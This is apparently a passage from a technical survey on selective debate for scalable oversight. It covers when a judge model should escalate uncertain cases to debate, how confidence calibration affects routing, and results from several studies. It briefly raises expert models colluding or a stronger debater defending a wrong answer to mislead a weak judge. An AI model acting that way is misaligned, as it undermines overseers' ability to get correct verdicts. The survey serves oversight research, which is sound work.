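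The loss from a wrong routing decision is the distance between P(x) − D(x) and the threshold c. Misjudging a case near the threshold does little damage, so estimates there can be rough. The worst mistakes are debating cases where debate does real harm and skipping cases where it would help a lot.

The penalty for using the protocol can vary from case to case, for instance because a debate about a long contract takes longer to read. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for consulting an expert as α times the expert's error plus a fixed amount β. If the expert's errors count the same as anyone else's, α is 1 and β is c in the rule above. Where approving a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one, the overseer can replace accuracy with expected harm on both sides of the rule.

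### Rejecting a case and handing it to someone

The earliest version of this rule comes from pattern recognition. In 1970, C. K. Chow analysed systems that may refuse to classify an input. If refusing carries a penalty of c, and a guess made with confidence q is wrong with probability 1 − q, the system should refuse whenever 1 − q exceeds c. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes the problem as "to predict only if one is 1-c confident".

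Chow's rule doesn't depend on who handles the rejected case. As Jitkrittum and colleagues point out, it matches the escalation rule when whoever receives the case is always right, since P(x) is then 1. Judges are far from always right after a debate. Suppose a debate costs 0.05 and leaves the judge right 70% of the time, whatever the judge's initial confidence. Chow's rule would escalate every case below 95% confidence, but the correct threshold is 65%. If the judge is 80% likely to be right alone, following Chow's rule would add the cost of a debate and lower the chance of a right verdict to 70%.

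Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, extended rejection to account for the other decision-maker and called this learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag showed that when consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. Their expert may have information the classifier lacks, so the system must predict how useful that information will be without seeing it. A judge faces the same problem when only the debaters can read the source article.

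Mozannar and Sontag also train the classifier and the deferral rule together. In their illustration, an expert handles the majority group perfectly, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to separate the classes well in neither. A classifier trained together with the deferral rule can leave the majority group to the expert and be fitted to the minority group, where a straight line does separate the classes well. Similarly, a developer who trains a judge model for use with debate could focus the training on cases where debate does badly. If the judge is a human or an off-the-shelf model, the developer can adjust only the routing rule.

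Debate differs from these models in that the "expert" is the same judge after reading a transcript. A judge that gives proper weight to its first impression will therefore tend to do better after debate on the cases where it did well before. For such a judge, P(x) rises with confidence, and the fixed 70% in the example above is too low for confident cases. How fast P(x) rises depends on how well the judge resists bad arguments, so it has to be measured for each judge.

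### When a confidence threshold is enough

A confidence threshold can match the escalation rule for every minimum gain the rule might require only if the gain from the protocol never rises with the judge's confidence. Suppose instead that debate adds two points when the judge is 55% confident and twelve when it is 70% confident. If the rule requires a gain of at least five points, it sends the 70% case to debate but not the 55% case. No single threshold can do that, because any threshold high enough to include the 70% case also includes the 55% case.

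Jitkrittum and colleagues require that sorting cases by the first model's chance of being right give the same order as sorting them by its advantage over the second. If the cost is fixed and known, a weaker condition is enough, namely that the gain starts above the cost and drops below it only once.

The condition holds when g and h, the rates of helpful and harmful flips in the previous section's formula, don't depend on confidence. The gain is

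(1 − p)g − ph = g − p(g + h),

which falls in a straight line as p, the judge's chance of being right alone, rises. The protocol is worth its cost when p is below (g − c)/(g + h).

The flip counts from the experiment by Carro and colleagues give very different thresholds for two judges of almost equal initial accuracy. If using debate carried no penalty, Claude Sonnet 4 should have used it only on cases where its chance of being right alone was below about 63%, and GPT-5.2 only where its chance was below about 97%. A penalty of 0.05 per debate lowers these thresholds to about 45% and 86%. On a question with two possible answers, a judge's confidence in its verdict never falls below 50% if that confidence is accurate, so with this penalty Claude Sonnet 4 should not have used debate at all. These thresholds are only illustrative, because each judge had only about 30 wrong verdicts to correct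 and the flip rates probably vary with confidence.

Debate may correct very little in the cases where the judge is least certain, because those may be the cases where it can't follow either side's argument. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their inexpensive judge with GPT-6 and sorted the items by how many of 13 other models got them wrong. The two judges were almost level on the easiest items and exactly level on the hardest, while GPT-6 led by 13 to 15 points in the middle. They measured difficulty rather than confidence and tested a stronger judge rather than a debate, but the result shows that escalating doesn't necessarily help most where the first judge does worst.

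Jitkrittum and colleagues produced three such failures with image classifiers:

- **A specialist second model.** They paired a general classifier with a larger one trained on every dog picture in a large photo collection but only 2 or 4% of the other pictures. Deferring whenever the general classifier was unsure sent the dog specialist pictures it could not recognise. Taking the specialist's confidence into account gave much better results.
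- **Noisy labels.** They assigned random labels to the training images of some classes. Both models were then at chance on those classes, so deferring them wasted the budget.
- **A shift between training and use.** They trained both models on few examples of some classes and tested them on equal numbers of all. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, which the smaller model's confidence did not reveal.

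Debate may resemble the dog specialist if it helps when the judge can check a quotation but doesn't help when the answer depends on a derivation the judge can't follow. A question with no settled answer resembles the noisy labels, since the judge will be unsure and no protocol can help.

Instead of using a plain confidence threshold, a routing rule can predict whether the second model would help. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained small neural networks to estimate, from the first model's probabilities alone, whether the second model would be right where the first was wrong. These networks did better than a confidence threshold in all three settings. But when the researchers made the specialist less specialised, one network overfitted. Although it was tiny, it did much better on its training data than on new pictures. If the second model's errors can't be predicted from the first model's output,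 a learned rule behaves like a confidence threshold.

These experiments show how a threshold can fail, but not how often it fails for judges of arguments. With a few hundred labelled cases, an overseer would probably do better with a simpler rule, such as one threshold for factual questions and another for mathematical ones. Thresholds can also differ by verdict. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, a pattern recognition paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. A judge that wrongly rejects good answers more often than it approves bad ones could escalate its rejections more readily.

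### Setting the threshold

Nobody knows P(x) − D(x) in advance, so an overseer has to estimate it from cases with known answers. The overseer runs every labelled case through the protocol, however confident the judge was at first, as Carro and colleagues did in their experiment. A case scores +1 if the protocol flips the judge's answer from wrong to right, −1 if it flips it from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. A threshold's net gain on these cases is the total score of those where the judge's initial confidence was below it, minus c for each.

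The labelled cases should come from the workload the scheme will serve, because the right threshold can vary greatly between tasks. Li and colleagues' scheme stayed within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy without escalating any cases on one benchmark, but had to escalate 90% of cases to do so on another.

The threshold that scores best on a sample will usually do somewhat worse on new cases, because its score is partly due to luck. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 from a small set of thresholds at which accuracy peaked, and reported its accuracy on the same 1,918 sentences they had used to choose it. Their gain of 1.6 points is therefore probably a little high, although other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone. It is safer to choose a threshold on one set of labelled cases and measure its accuracy on another.

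The size of the gain is also uncertain when the sample is small. Suppose 30 of 100 labelled cases fall below a candidate threshold, and debate changes six of the judge's answers from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The observed gain on those 30 cases is 13 points, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is about −2 points, so debate could be doing slight harm. With three times as many cases and the same proportions, the lower bound would be nearly +5 points.

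Li and colleagues build this caution into their rule. For each labelled case, they take the correctness of their selective scheme minus that of the stronger judge used alone. If d̄ is the average of these differences, s_d their standard deviation and n the number of cases, a threshold passes when

d̄ − 1.645 s_d/√n ≥ −0.02.

Among the thresholds that pass, they then pick the one that escalates the fewest cases. If none passes, they escalate everything. In repeated draws of about 100 labelled cases, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 5% with this method, compared with 40–50% with a rule that required only d̄ ≥ −0.02.

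Their rule sends a case to the stronger judge when there is little evidence, because they already trust that judge. An overseer has less reason to trust debate, which has raised some judges' accuracy and lowered others'. Direct answering is therefore the better default when evidence is limited, and the overseer should adopt a threshold for using debate only if the lower bound on its gain over direct answering exceeds the cost of the debates.

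A change in the workload doesn't always require a new threshold. If the 1,000-case workload became half confident and half uncertain cases, with the same accuracies within each group, debating only the uncertain ones would still be best, with 82.5% accuracy against 80% for debating everything, though there would be more debates. The threshold needs resetting when the relation between the signal and the gain changes, which can happen with unfamiliar subjects, a new version of the judge or more persuasive debaters.

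If only unsure cases go to debate, the overseer can miss the point at which debate starts to help on confident ones. To check, the overseer has to debate a random sample of confident cases and obtain the right answers. The same sample can be used to estimate how many confident verdicts are wrong. It can't be very small, because if 5% of confident verdicts are wrong, a sample of 40 will contain only about two errors.

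All these methods need known correct answers, and people use debate partly because they don't have them. An overseer can use specialists' answers or cases whose outcomes later became known, but few of these will be available for the hardest questions. Applying the threshold to questions nobody can check assumes that confidence and debate work the same way on them as on the questions used to set it.

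### Choosing among several protocols

When more than one protocol is available, the rule scores each protocol k as Pₖ(x) − cₖ, its expected accuracy minus a penalty for the resources it uses. It compares these scores with the accuracy of direct answering and picks the highest. An overseer might answer directly when confident, use consultancy when moderately uncertain and use debate when more uncertain still, if each choice is best at that level of uncertainty.

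*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, gives some evidence that the best protocol depends on the judge. It compares debate with a procedure in which two expert models try to settle their disagreement. In each turn, the experts identify the crux, the premise or step where their arguments diverge, and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. In the debates, each expert must defend its initial answer throughout. In both procedures, the judge reads the transcript and then gives the verdict.

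The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two experts was initially right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

The low starting point makes every protocol look more useful than it was. Picking at random between the experts' two answers would have been right half the time, so these judges gained nothing from the debates beyond a shortlist of two answers. Always siding with the more accurate expert in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, slightly more than disagreement resolution, but an overseer would have to know which expert was more accurate.

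Disagreement resolution also leaves the judge little to do. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The protocol's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on whether the experts agree on the correct answer. The study assumes that they follow instructions and reason reliably. If two experts shared a mistake or colluded, these judges would almost always accept their answer.

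To see whether a stronger judge would change the comparison, the researchers added GPT-4 and ranked the three judges on each dataset by their accuracy alone. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points in the two stronger tiers. Weaker judges probably do better with an answer the experts have agreed on because they can't follow a sustained debate well enough to learn from it, as stronger judges can.

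The evidence for switching protocols on this basis is thin. It comes from one pair of experts, because judges' unaided accuracy hardly varied on the other pair's questions. The ranking also rests on small differences. On one dataset, Gemma-3-4B answered only two more of the 126 questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini when judging alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 15.9 points with Gemma-3-4B as the judge and by 3.6 points with GPT-4o-mini, the reverse of the overall trend.

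Judge strength describes the judge, not the case, so it can help an overseer choose a protocol for a whole workload but not for individual cases within it. Choosing case by case would require knowing each protocol's accuracy at each level of the judge's confidence. With three protocols and three confidence bands, that takes nine estimates, each based on a fraction of the labelled cases. The more combinations an overseer compares, the more likely it is that the best-looking one came out ahead by chance.

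## Is a judge's confidence reliable enough to route on?

A confidence threshold helps only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Language-model judges are usually overconfident, but routing can still work, because a judge can state percentages that are far too high and still give lower ones to its wrong verdicts than to its right ones.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two hypothetical judges are each right on 80 of 100 cases. The first always states 80% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, because it is right as often as it claims, but any threshold escalates either all of its cases or none. The second states 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong. It is overconfident, yet a threshold of 95% escalates all 20 of its errors and nothing else. An overseer would need cases with known answers to find that threshold. An overseer who instead took the percentages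 at face value and escalated everything below 75% would escalate nothing.

Researchers usually measure calibration by expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort verdicts into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right verdicts, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The constant judge has an ECE of 0. The overconfident judge's ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.188 if 90% and 99% fall in different bins, and 0.172 if they share one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the choice of bins can change which method looks best.

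The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant judge scores 0.5 and the overconfident judge scores 1.

Recalibration adjusts a judge's confidence using a formula fitted to known answers. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of every confidence by the same number. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that any strictly increasing formula leaves AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the verdicts ranked in the same order by confidence. Recalibration could therefore correct the overconfident judge's percentages, but it could not make the constant judge useful for routing. Recalibration matters when a rule needs a true probability, as the cut-off (g − c)/(g + h) in the previous section does. An overseer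 who fits the threshold directly to labelled cases does not need it.

AUROC is also limited because it averages over all possible thresholds. Suppose one judge is less confident in three-quarters of its errors than in any right verdict, and more confident in the remaining quarter than in any right verdict. Another judge has the same confidence in all its errors, higher than in a quarter of its right verdicts and lower than in the rest. Both have an AUROC of 0.75. With the first judge, a threshold can catch three-quarters of the errors without escalating any right verdicts, but catching the rest requires sending every case to debate. With the second, escalating a quarter of the right verdicts catches every error. An overseer therefore needs to know both the AUROC and how many errors lie above the threshold.

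A pilot study in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) found a real model that resembles the overconfident judge. GPT-6 Luna answered 1,000 legal questions by choosing the correct holding (a court's legal conclusion) and stating its confidence. When no option was correct and it should have abstained, it still picked one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.91 in those picks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.29. Even so, discarding answers with confidence below 0.90 reduced wrong picks to about the same level as letting a separate, better-calibrated model veto answers. The model was answering questions rather than judging other systems' answers, but the same lesson about thresholds applies.

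### Four ways to measure confidence

**Token probability.** A language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. If the judge must answer A or B, its confidence in A is

p(A) = e^(l_A) / (e^(l_A) + e^(l_B)),

where l_A and l_B are the two logits. A lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. This takes no extra model calls, but the provider has to disclose the scores, and not every provider does.

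The probability of a token is different from the probability that a verdict is right. A judge that reasons in writing before it answers may have settled on A several sentences earlier, so the final letter can get a probability near 1 even if the reasoning was poor. For longer answers, Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability between them, and that long answers look less likely because they contain more tokens. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, correct for this by averaging over tokens and subtracting the score the model gives the same answer when it sees no question.

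The choice of tokens to measure also matters. In *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini argue for and against the merits of student essays, while another model flagged severe failures such as invented evidence. Confidence statistics from the first few tokens predicted those failures with an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.76 on two sets of essays when the argument was supportive, but only about 0.63 when it was critical. These figures come from the best of many candidate statistics, so they would probably be lower on new essays. They also concern debaters' arguments rather than a judge's verdicts.

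The simplest way to measure a judge's confidence is to ask the judge to state it. This adds only a few words to the output and works with any model, and with people. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) asks models to solve a problem, reason about how sure they are, and then choose one of ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Models trained to reason at length stated their confidence more accurately than other models. That result comes from answering questions and may not hold for judging.

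Early findings on this method were mixed. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when prompted suitably, but that tuning on human feedback could make them overconfident. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues tried several ways of prompting for confidence and found that these helped only modestly and the models remained overconfident. Both studies used models that are now obsolete.

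A judge's stated confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), the prompt asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, and many gave high numbers alongside a verdict of "safe". They were apparently reporting confidence in their verdict instead. A routing rule that used those numbers literally would have flagged the judges' most confident approvals as likely unsafe. Models also tend to give only a few distinct values, and a threshold can't separate cases that all received 95%.

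**Agreement among repeated answers.** Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measure a judge's confidence as the share of its answers that agree with the majority, as Jain and colleagues did, but ask ten times instead of 50. This needs no access to logits, but it multiplies the computation for every case, including the easy ones where routing was supposed to save computation. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), AUROC on mathematical tasks rose with the number of samples, which means that confidence ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably.

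However, unanimous wrong votes are a recurring problem in selective debate among language models. Repeating the judgment may also reveal little because most verdicts stay the same, as 93.4% did in the clinical study.

Asking different models instead of one model repeatedly helps less than one might expect, because their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.21 across a panel of ten. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, the usual formula for the effective number of independent votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

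Judges are especially likely to share confident errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 errors that one judge made with high confidence. The median verdict of three other language models was the same wrong answer in 73 of them. A second opinion would therefore have exposed few of the errors that a confidence threshold misses.

Combining confidence from several sources makes the problem worse. If two models each give the same answer with 80% confidence and their evidence is independent, the combined probability is 0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), or 94%. If the second model only repeated the first one's evidence, the right figure is still 80%. Elahi and colleagues found that combining confidence this way made their system overconfident. They corrected it by multiplying the combined log-odds by a discount fitted to labelled cases.

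One sign of a judge's confidence is whether it still prefers the same answer when it sees the pair again in reverse order. If it does, the scheme accepts the verdict, and if it switches, the scheme escalates the case. This check takes one extra call. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and 12 to 15% of those from several MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones switched less often.

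Reversing the order of the answers can catch errors that repeating the question misses. *Reliability without Validity*, an evaluation of 21 judges based on about 541,000 judgments, found two judges in commercial use that gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again but had a severe position bias. A judge that always favours the first answer will give the same verdict every time the question is repeated, but a single reversal will expose the bias. Reversal can't detect ordinary factual mistakes, because a judge that is wrong about the facts will usually choose the same wrong answer in either position. It is also less informative when the judge assesses only one answer.

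### How well confidence tracks judges' errors

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs of answers covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One answer in each pair is right and the other is subtly wrong. The table shows three of the worst-calibrated judges, with ECE in percentage points and accuracy measured when the judge stated its confidence.

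| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten samples | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 39.3 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 57.0 | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 74.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 |

No signal was best for all three judges, and both GPT models were less well calibrated with ten samples than with a single stated number. The two lowest accuracies are far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the scoring counted some unusable or inconsistent answers as wrong. If so, the scoring also exaggerated the calibration errors. The best judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, did much better, each with an ECE of about 12.

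Much of the difference between judges seems to come from accuracy rather than confidence. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, 13 of the 14 judges had an average stated confidence between 82 and 95%, although their accuracy ranged from 20 to 77%. An overseer could therefore learn very little from their average confidence about which judge to trust.

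The Brier score gives some evidence of whether a judge's confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones, which ECE can't show. It is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.13. It would have scored 0.18 by always stating its overall accuracy of 77% as its confidence, so its confidence distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. GPT-4o scored 0.40, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always stating 50%.

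Newer judges also make confident errors. When Li and colleagues had judges compare pairs of answers, 25 to 41% of GPT-6's errors had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 12 to 21% of JEV's.

Judges' confidence is also less informative on some tasks than on others. In the same study, the AUROC of JEV's confidence fell from 0.84 when the two answers were written in a similar style to 0.76 when the wrong one was more elaborate. When judges had to assess longer prose without a reference text, every language model tested performed close to chance but was still confident. Either task may look easy to a judge, because polished writing can make a wrong answer seem clearly right.

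Afrin and Shihab tested whether a judge's confidence means the same thing on different tasks. They had 13 judges estimate the probability that an answer was correct on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, summarising and reading comprehension. For the eight main judges, all small open models, the average Brier score before any correction was 0.41, again worse than stating 50% every time. When a correction fitted on one task was applied to another, it made the estimates worse in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled answers from the new task. Larger judges may have smaller errors to correct, but they also need labels from the new task if their scores mean something different there.

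Checking whether accuracy has changed between tasks is a poor way to detect such a change. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half 25%, and both figures are accurate. On a new task, the judge gives the same mix of scores and half the answers are still correct, but those scored at 75% are now correct a quarter of the time and those scored at 25% are correct three-quarters of the time. Average accuracy and the spread of scores are unchanged, but the scores used for routing now rank the answers in the wrong order. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without assumptions about how the tasks are related, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task using only unlabelled cases from it.

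The meaning of a score can also change when errors become rarer. By the clinical study's calculation, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be about real faults if 1% of actions were faulty, compared with 63% if 5% were faulty. The judge is equally good at spotting faults in both settings, but an overseer who set a threshold where faults were common and then used it where they were rare would escalate many more false alarms per real fault.

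### Why to measure confidence before the protocol

Confidence measured after a debate comes too late for routing, and it reflects how persuasive the arguments were as well as how much the judge knew.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) found that debaters became more overconfident as they argued. They held 60 debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, each debater privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two estimates should average 50%. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were at least 75%.

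Some debaters might have had good reason to expect a weak opponent, so the researchers also had models debate copies of themselves. Average confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that each side's chance of winning was exactly 50%, the models' average confidence started at 50% but rose to 57.1%. A debate can't raise both sides' chances of winning, so hearing the other side's case should have made at least some of the models less confident.

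This result comes from debaters with a side to defend, so it doesn't show that reading a debate makes judges, who have no side, overconfident. It is evidence against using debaters' confidence to tell who is right or as a routing signal. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to state calibrated confidence before letting other models take it into account, because they consider untrained models' stated confidence too unreliable to share.

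Elahi and colleagues measured confidence before and after discussion. Two models answered a question, read each other's reasoning once and answered again. The researchers then discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. With token probabilities as the confidence signal, this average rose by 7.6 points after discussion on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. It fell by 5.3 points on EZStance, a test of identifying a writer's stance, and by 1.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. The measure depends on overall accuracy as well as how well confidence ranks the answers, so the gain on MMLU may partly reflect better answers. Still, a threshold fitted before discussion may not work afterwards.

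Confidence measured after a protocol can also help decide whether to accept a changed answer. Elahi and colleagues let a model replace its first answer only if its confidence rises by more than a fitted amount. In all 12 comparisons, this check combined with a rule for merging the two models' confidence ranked final answers better than single models and ordinary discussion did. A selective scheme could add a similar check after debate, with its own threshold fitted to post-debate confidence.

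### Confident errors that debate corrected

Vamosi and Forkert (2026), in *CRAwDAD*, counted the confident errors that debate corrected in a test of 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One question is whether talent affects how hard students work, given that the two are negatively correlated among students admitted to elite institutions. The answer is no, because the correlation arises from admission, which selects students who have at least one of the two qualities.

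The procedure used two open models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. One answered first and stated its confidence, and the other reviewed the answer. They debated only if they disagreed, for at most two more turns. This raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1.

Debate corrected 577 wrong first answers that had been given with confidence above 90%. A scheme that accepted every answer above 90% would have kept all 577 errors. Vamosi and Forkert say that relying on the first speaker's confidence alone would have lowered accuracy by 5.7%. That figure matches 577 divided by 10,112, so they appear to have counted only the corrections. The net loss would be the corrections minus the confident right answers that debate overturned. When the models disagreed, debate corrected far more answers than it spoiled, so there probably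 was a net loss, but it would have been smaller than 5.7 points.

The prompt made confidence a worse signal than it might have been. The researchers told the first model to be confident, because in early trials the models doubted themselves and took much longer to answer. Stated confidence never fell below 60%, and the models were generally as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so a confidence threshold would do little to separate the two. The experiment also had two models of similar ability try to persuade each other, with no weaker judge.

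Vamosi and Forkert's own trigger, disagreement with a second model, did find these errors. It requires a second answer to every question, but on the easiest third of the questions the models agreed at once 93% of the time and needed no further turns. Disagreement is useful only when the second model doesn't share the first one's mistakes, which is partly why Vamosi and Forkert chose two different models.

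### Tests to run before relying on a threshold

An overseer can check whether the judge's confidence is reliable enough to route on by testing the judge on cases from the intended workload that have known answers. The judge should answer them alone, with the same prompt and settings it will use in deployment.

1. **Check the ranking within each kind of task.** Compute AUROC separately for, say, factual and mathematical questions. A pooled figure can look good merely because the judge is less confident about mathematics and also worse at it. Small samples are imprecise. With 80 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, a measured AUROC of 0.75 could be off by about 0.12 either way. If the plausible range includes 0.5, there is no good evidence that the signal beats escalating cases at random.

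2. **Compare confidence with a simpler signal.** Try sorting the cases by the length of the answer or the type of question instead. When Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on tasks with many steps, the agents' confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number did. If a simpler signal does as well, the overseer can use it and skip the cost of measuring confidence.

3. **Put an upper limit on confident errors.** *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes a method that counts the errors among labelled verdicts above a threshold and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. Two errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a 95% upper limit of about 6%. To show that the rate is below 5%, an overseer needs at least 59 accepted verdicts without a single error. The threshold must be fixed before this count or chosen on other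 cases.

4. **Reverse the options on the accepted cases.** Verdicts that change with the order should mostly fall below the threshold. If many confident verdicts also change, the judge's confidence doesn't reflect its position bias, and the scheme should escalate on reversal as well.

5. **Repeat the tests after any change to the judge, the prompt or the kind of question.** Sixteen new labels were enough for a useful recalibration in the experiments by Afrin and Shihab, but they are too few for a tight limit on confident errors. If only the percentages have shifted, refitting the threshold will restore the routing. If the ranking has failed, no new threshold will help, and the overseer needs another signal or a single procedure for every case of that kind.

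## What happened when language models debated only the uncertain cases?

Most tests of selective debate have tried to get better answers from models of roughly equal ability, not to help a weak judge oversee stronger systems. Eo et al. and Hu et al. both test discussion among peers. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) tests something closer to a contest. The prompts in its technical report, *iMAD* (2025), start the debaters on opposing sides before a judge, but a debater may later concede, and the same model plays every role.

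These experiments can show whether a signal measured beforehand identifies the cases that discussion improves, but not how a weak judge would do on those cases against a stronger debater determined to defend a wrong answer. Such a debater might do the most harm in the cases where the judge is least sure, which are the ones a threshold sends to debate.

### A threshold on average token probability

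In *Debate Only When Necessary*, Eo and colleagues score a model's confidence by averaging the token probabilities across its reasoning and its answer, so the score depends mostly on how predictable the wording is. If a model gives each of 99 reasoning tokens a probability of 0.95 and its one-token answer only 0.40, the score is still 0.94.

Accepting an answer without debate takes one call, and debating it takes six. Eo and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. They scored each threshold by rescaling its accuracy and its share of debates skipped from 0 (the worst of the three) to 1 (the best), then adding the two. They subtracted a penalty if accuracy was well below the best threshold's, or if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of debates were skipped. This method can therefore give up some accuracy to save calls. For Llama-3.1 8B on StrategyQA, a set of 229 yes-or-no questions that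 require unstated reasoning steps, they chose 0.8, which gave 163 right answers and took 2.5 calls per question. A threshold of 0.9 gave 164 but took 3.5 calls per question.

They appear to have chosen the threshold using the test questions, since they describe no separate set for this. In this example, they report a score of 1.19 for the chosen threshold, and calculating the score from the accuracies and call counts on the test questions gives almost the same number. Fan and colleagues also object that the scheme tunes its threshold on evaluation data. With only three candidate thresholds, the resulting bias is probably small, but most of the gains are small too.

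The table shows accuracy in per cent for the version that ends in a vote. MuSR is a set of 756 reasoning problems based on stories such as murder mysteries.

| Model | MuSR, alone | MuSR, full debate | MuSR, selective (calls) | StrategyQA, alone | StrategyQA, full debate | StrategyQA, selective (calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 43.0 | 44.6 | 45.5 (1.5) | 70.7 | 70.1 | 71.2 (2.5) |
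| Ministral 8B | 51.1 | 48.5 | 53.7 (1.5) | 67.7 | 70.7 | 68.1 (3.2) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.8 | 57.3 | 57.1 (1.8) | 78.2 | 79.0 | 80.8 (1.9) |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 56.3 | 57.3 | 57.8 (1.0) | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.5 (1.1) |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 57.8 | 58.7 | 59.4 (1.3) | 78.4 | 79.9 | 77.7 (2.6) |

Selective debate beat full debate in seven of the ten comparisons, with at most about half the calls. Both clear losses were on StrategyQA. Qwen-2.5 72B did worse with selective debate than with full debate or on its own, and Ministral 8B scored 2.6 points lower than with full debate. On 229 questions, the losses to full debate amount to five answers for Qwen and six for Ministral. Many of the gains are just as small. For example, Llama-3.1 8B answered only one more StrategyQA question correctly with selective debate than it did alone.

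Some of the gains can't have come from debate. Llama-3.3 70B averaged 1.02 calls per question on MuSR, which means it debated about three of the 756 questions, yet it got about 11 more right than the single-model baseline. The first answers must have differed between the two conditions, perhaps because the prompts differed.

Eo and colleagues report harmful flips only as a share of the answers that changed, so their number is unknown. On StrategyQA with a threshold of 0.9, this share was lower under selective debate than under full debate, falling from 60% to 13% for Llama-3.3 70B, from 50% to 34% for GPT-4o-mini and from 50% to 40% for Qwen-2.5 72B. But when these three models debated one another, it rose from 31% to 47%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of debating selectively, because debaters saw one another's confidence scores in the selective scheme but not in the full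 debates.

A cleaner test added the threshold to two existing debate procedures. With discussion among peers, Llama-3.3 70B improved from 80.4% to 83.4%, while Qwen-2.5 72B fell from 79.9% to 79.5%. In the other procedure, two models take opposing sides before a moderator. The threshold raised Llama from 79.0% to 79.9% and Qwen from 73.8% to 76.9%. This reduced the damage from adversarial debate, but both models still did slightly better alone, at 80.4% and 78.4%.

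### Predicting errors from a forced self-critique

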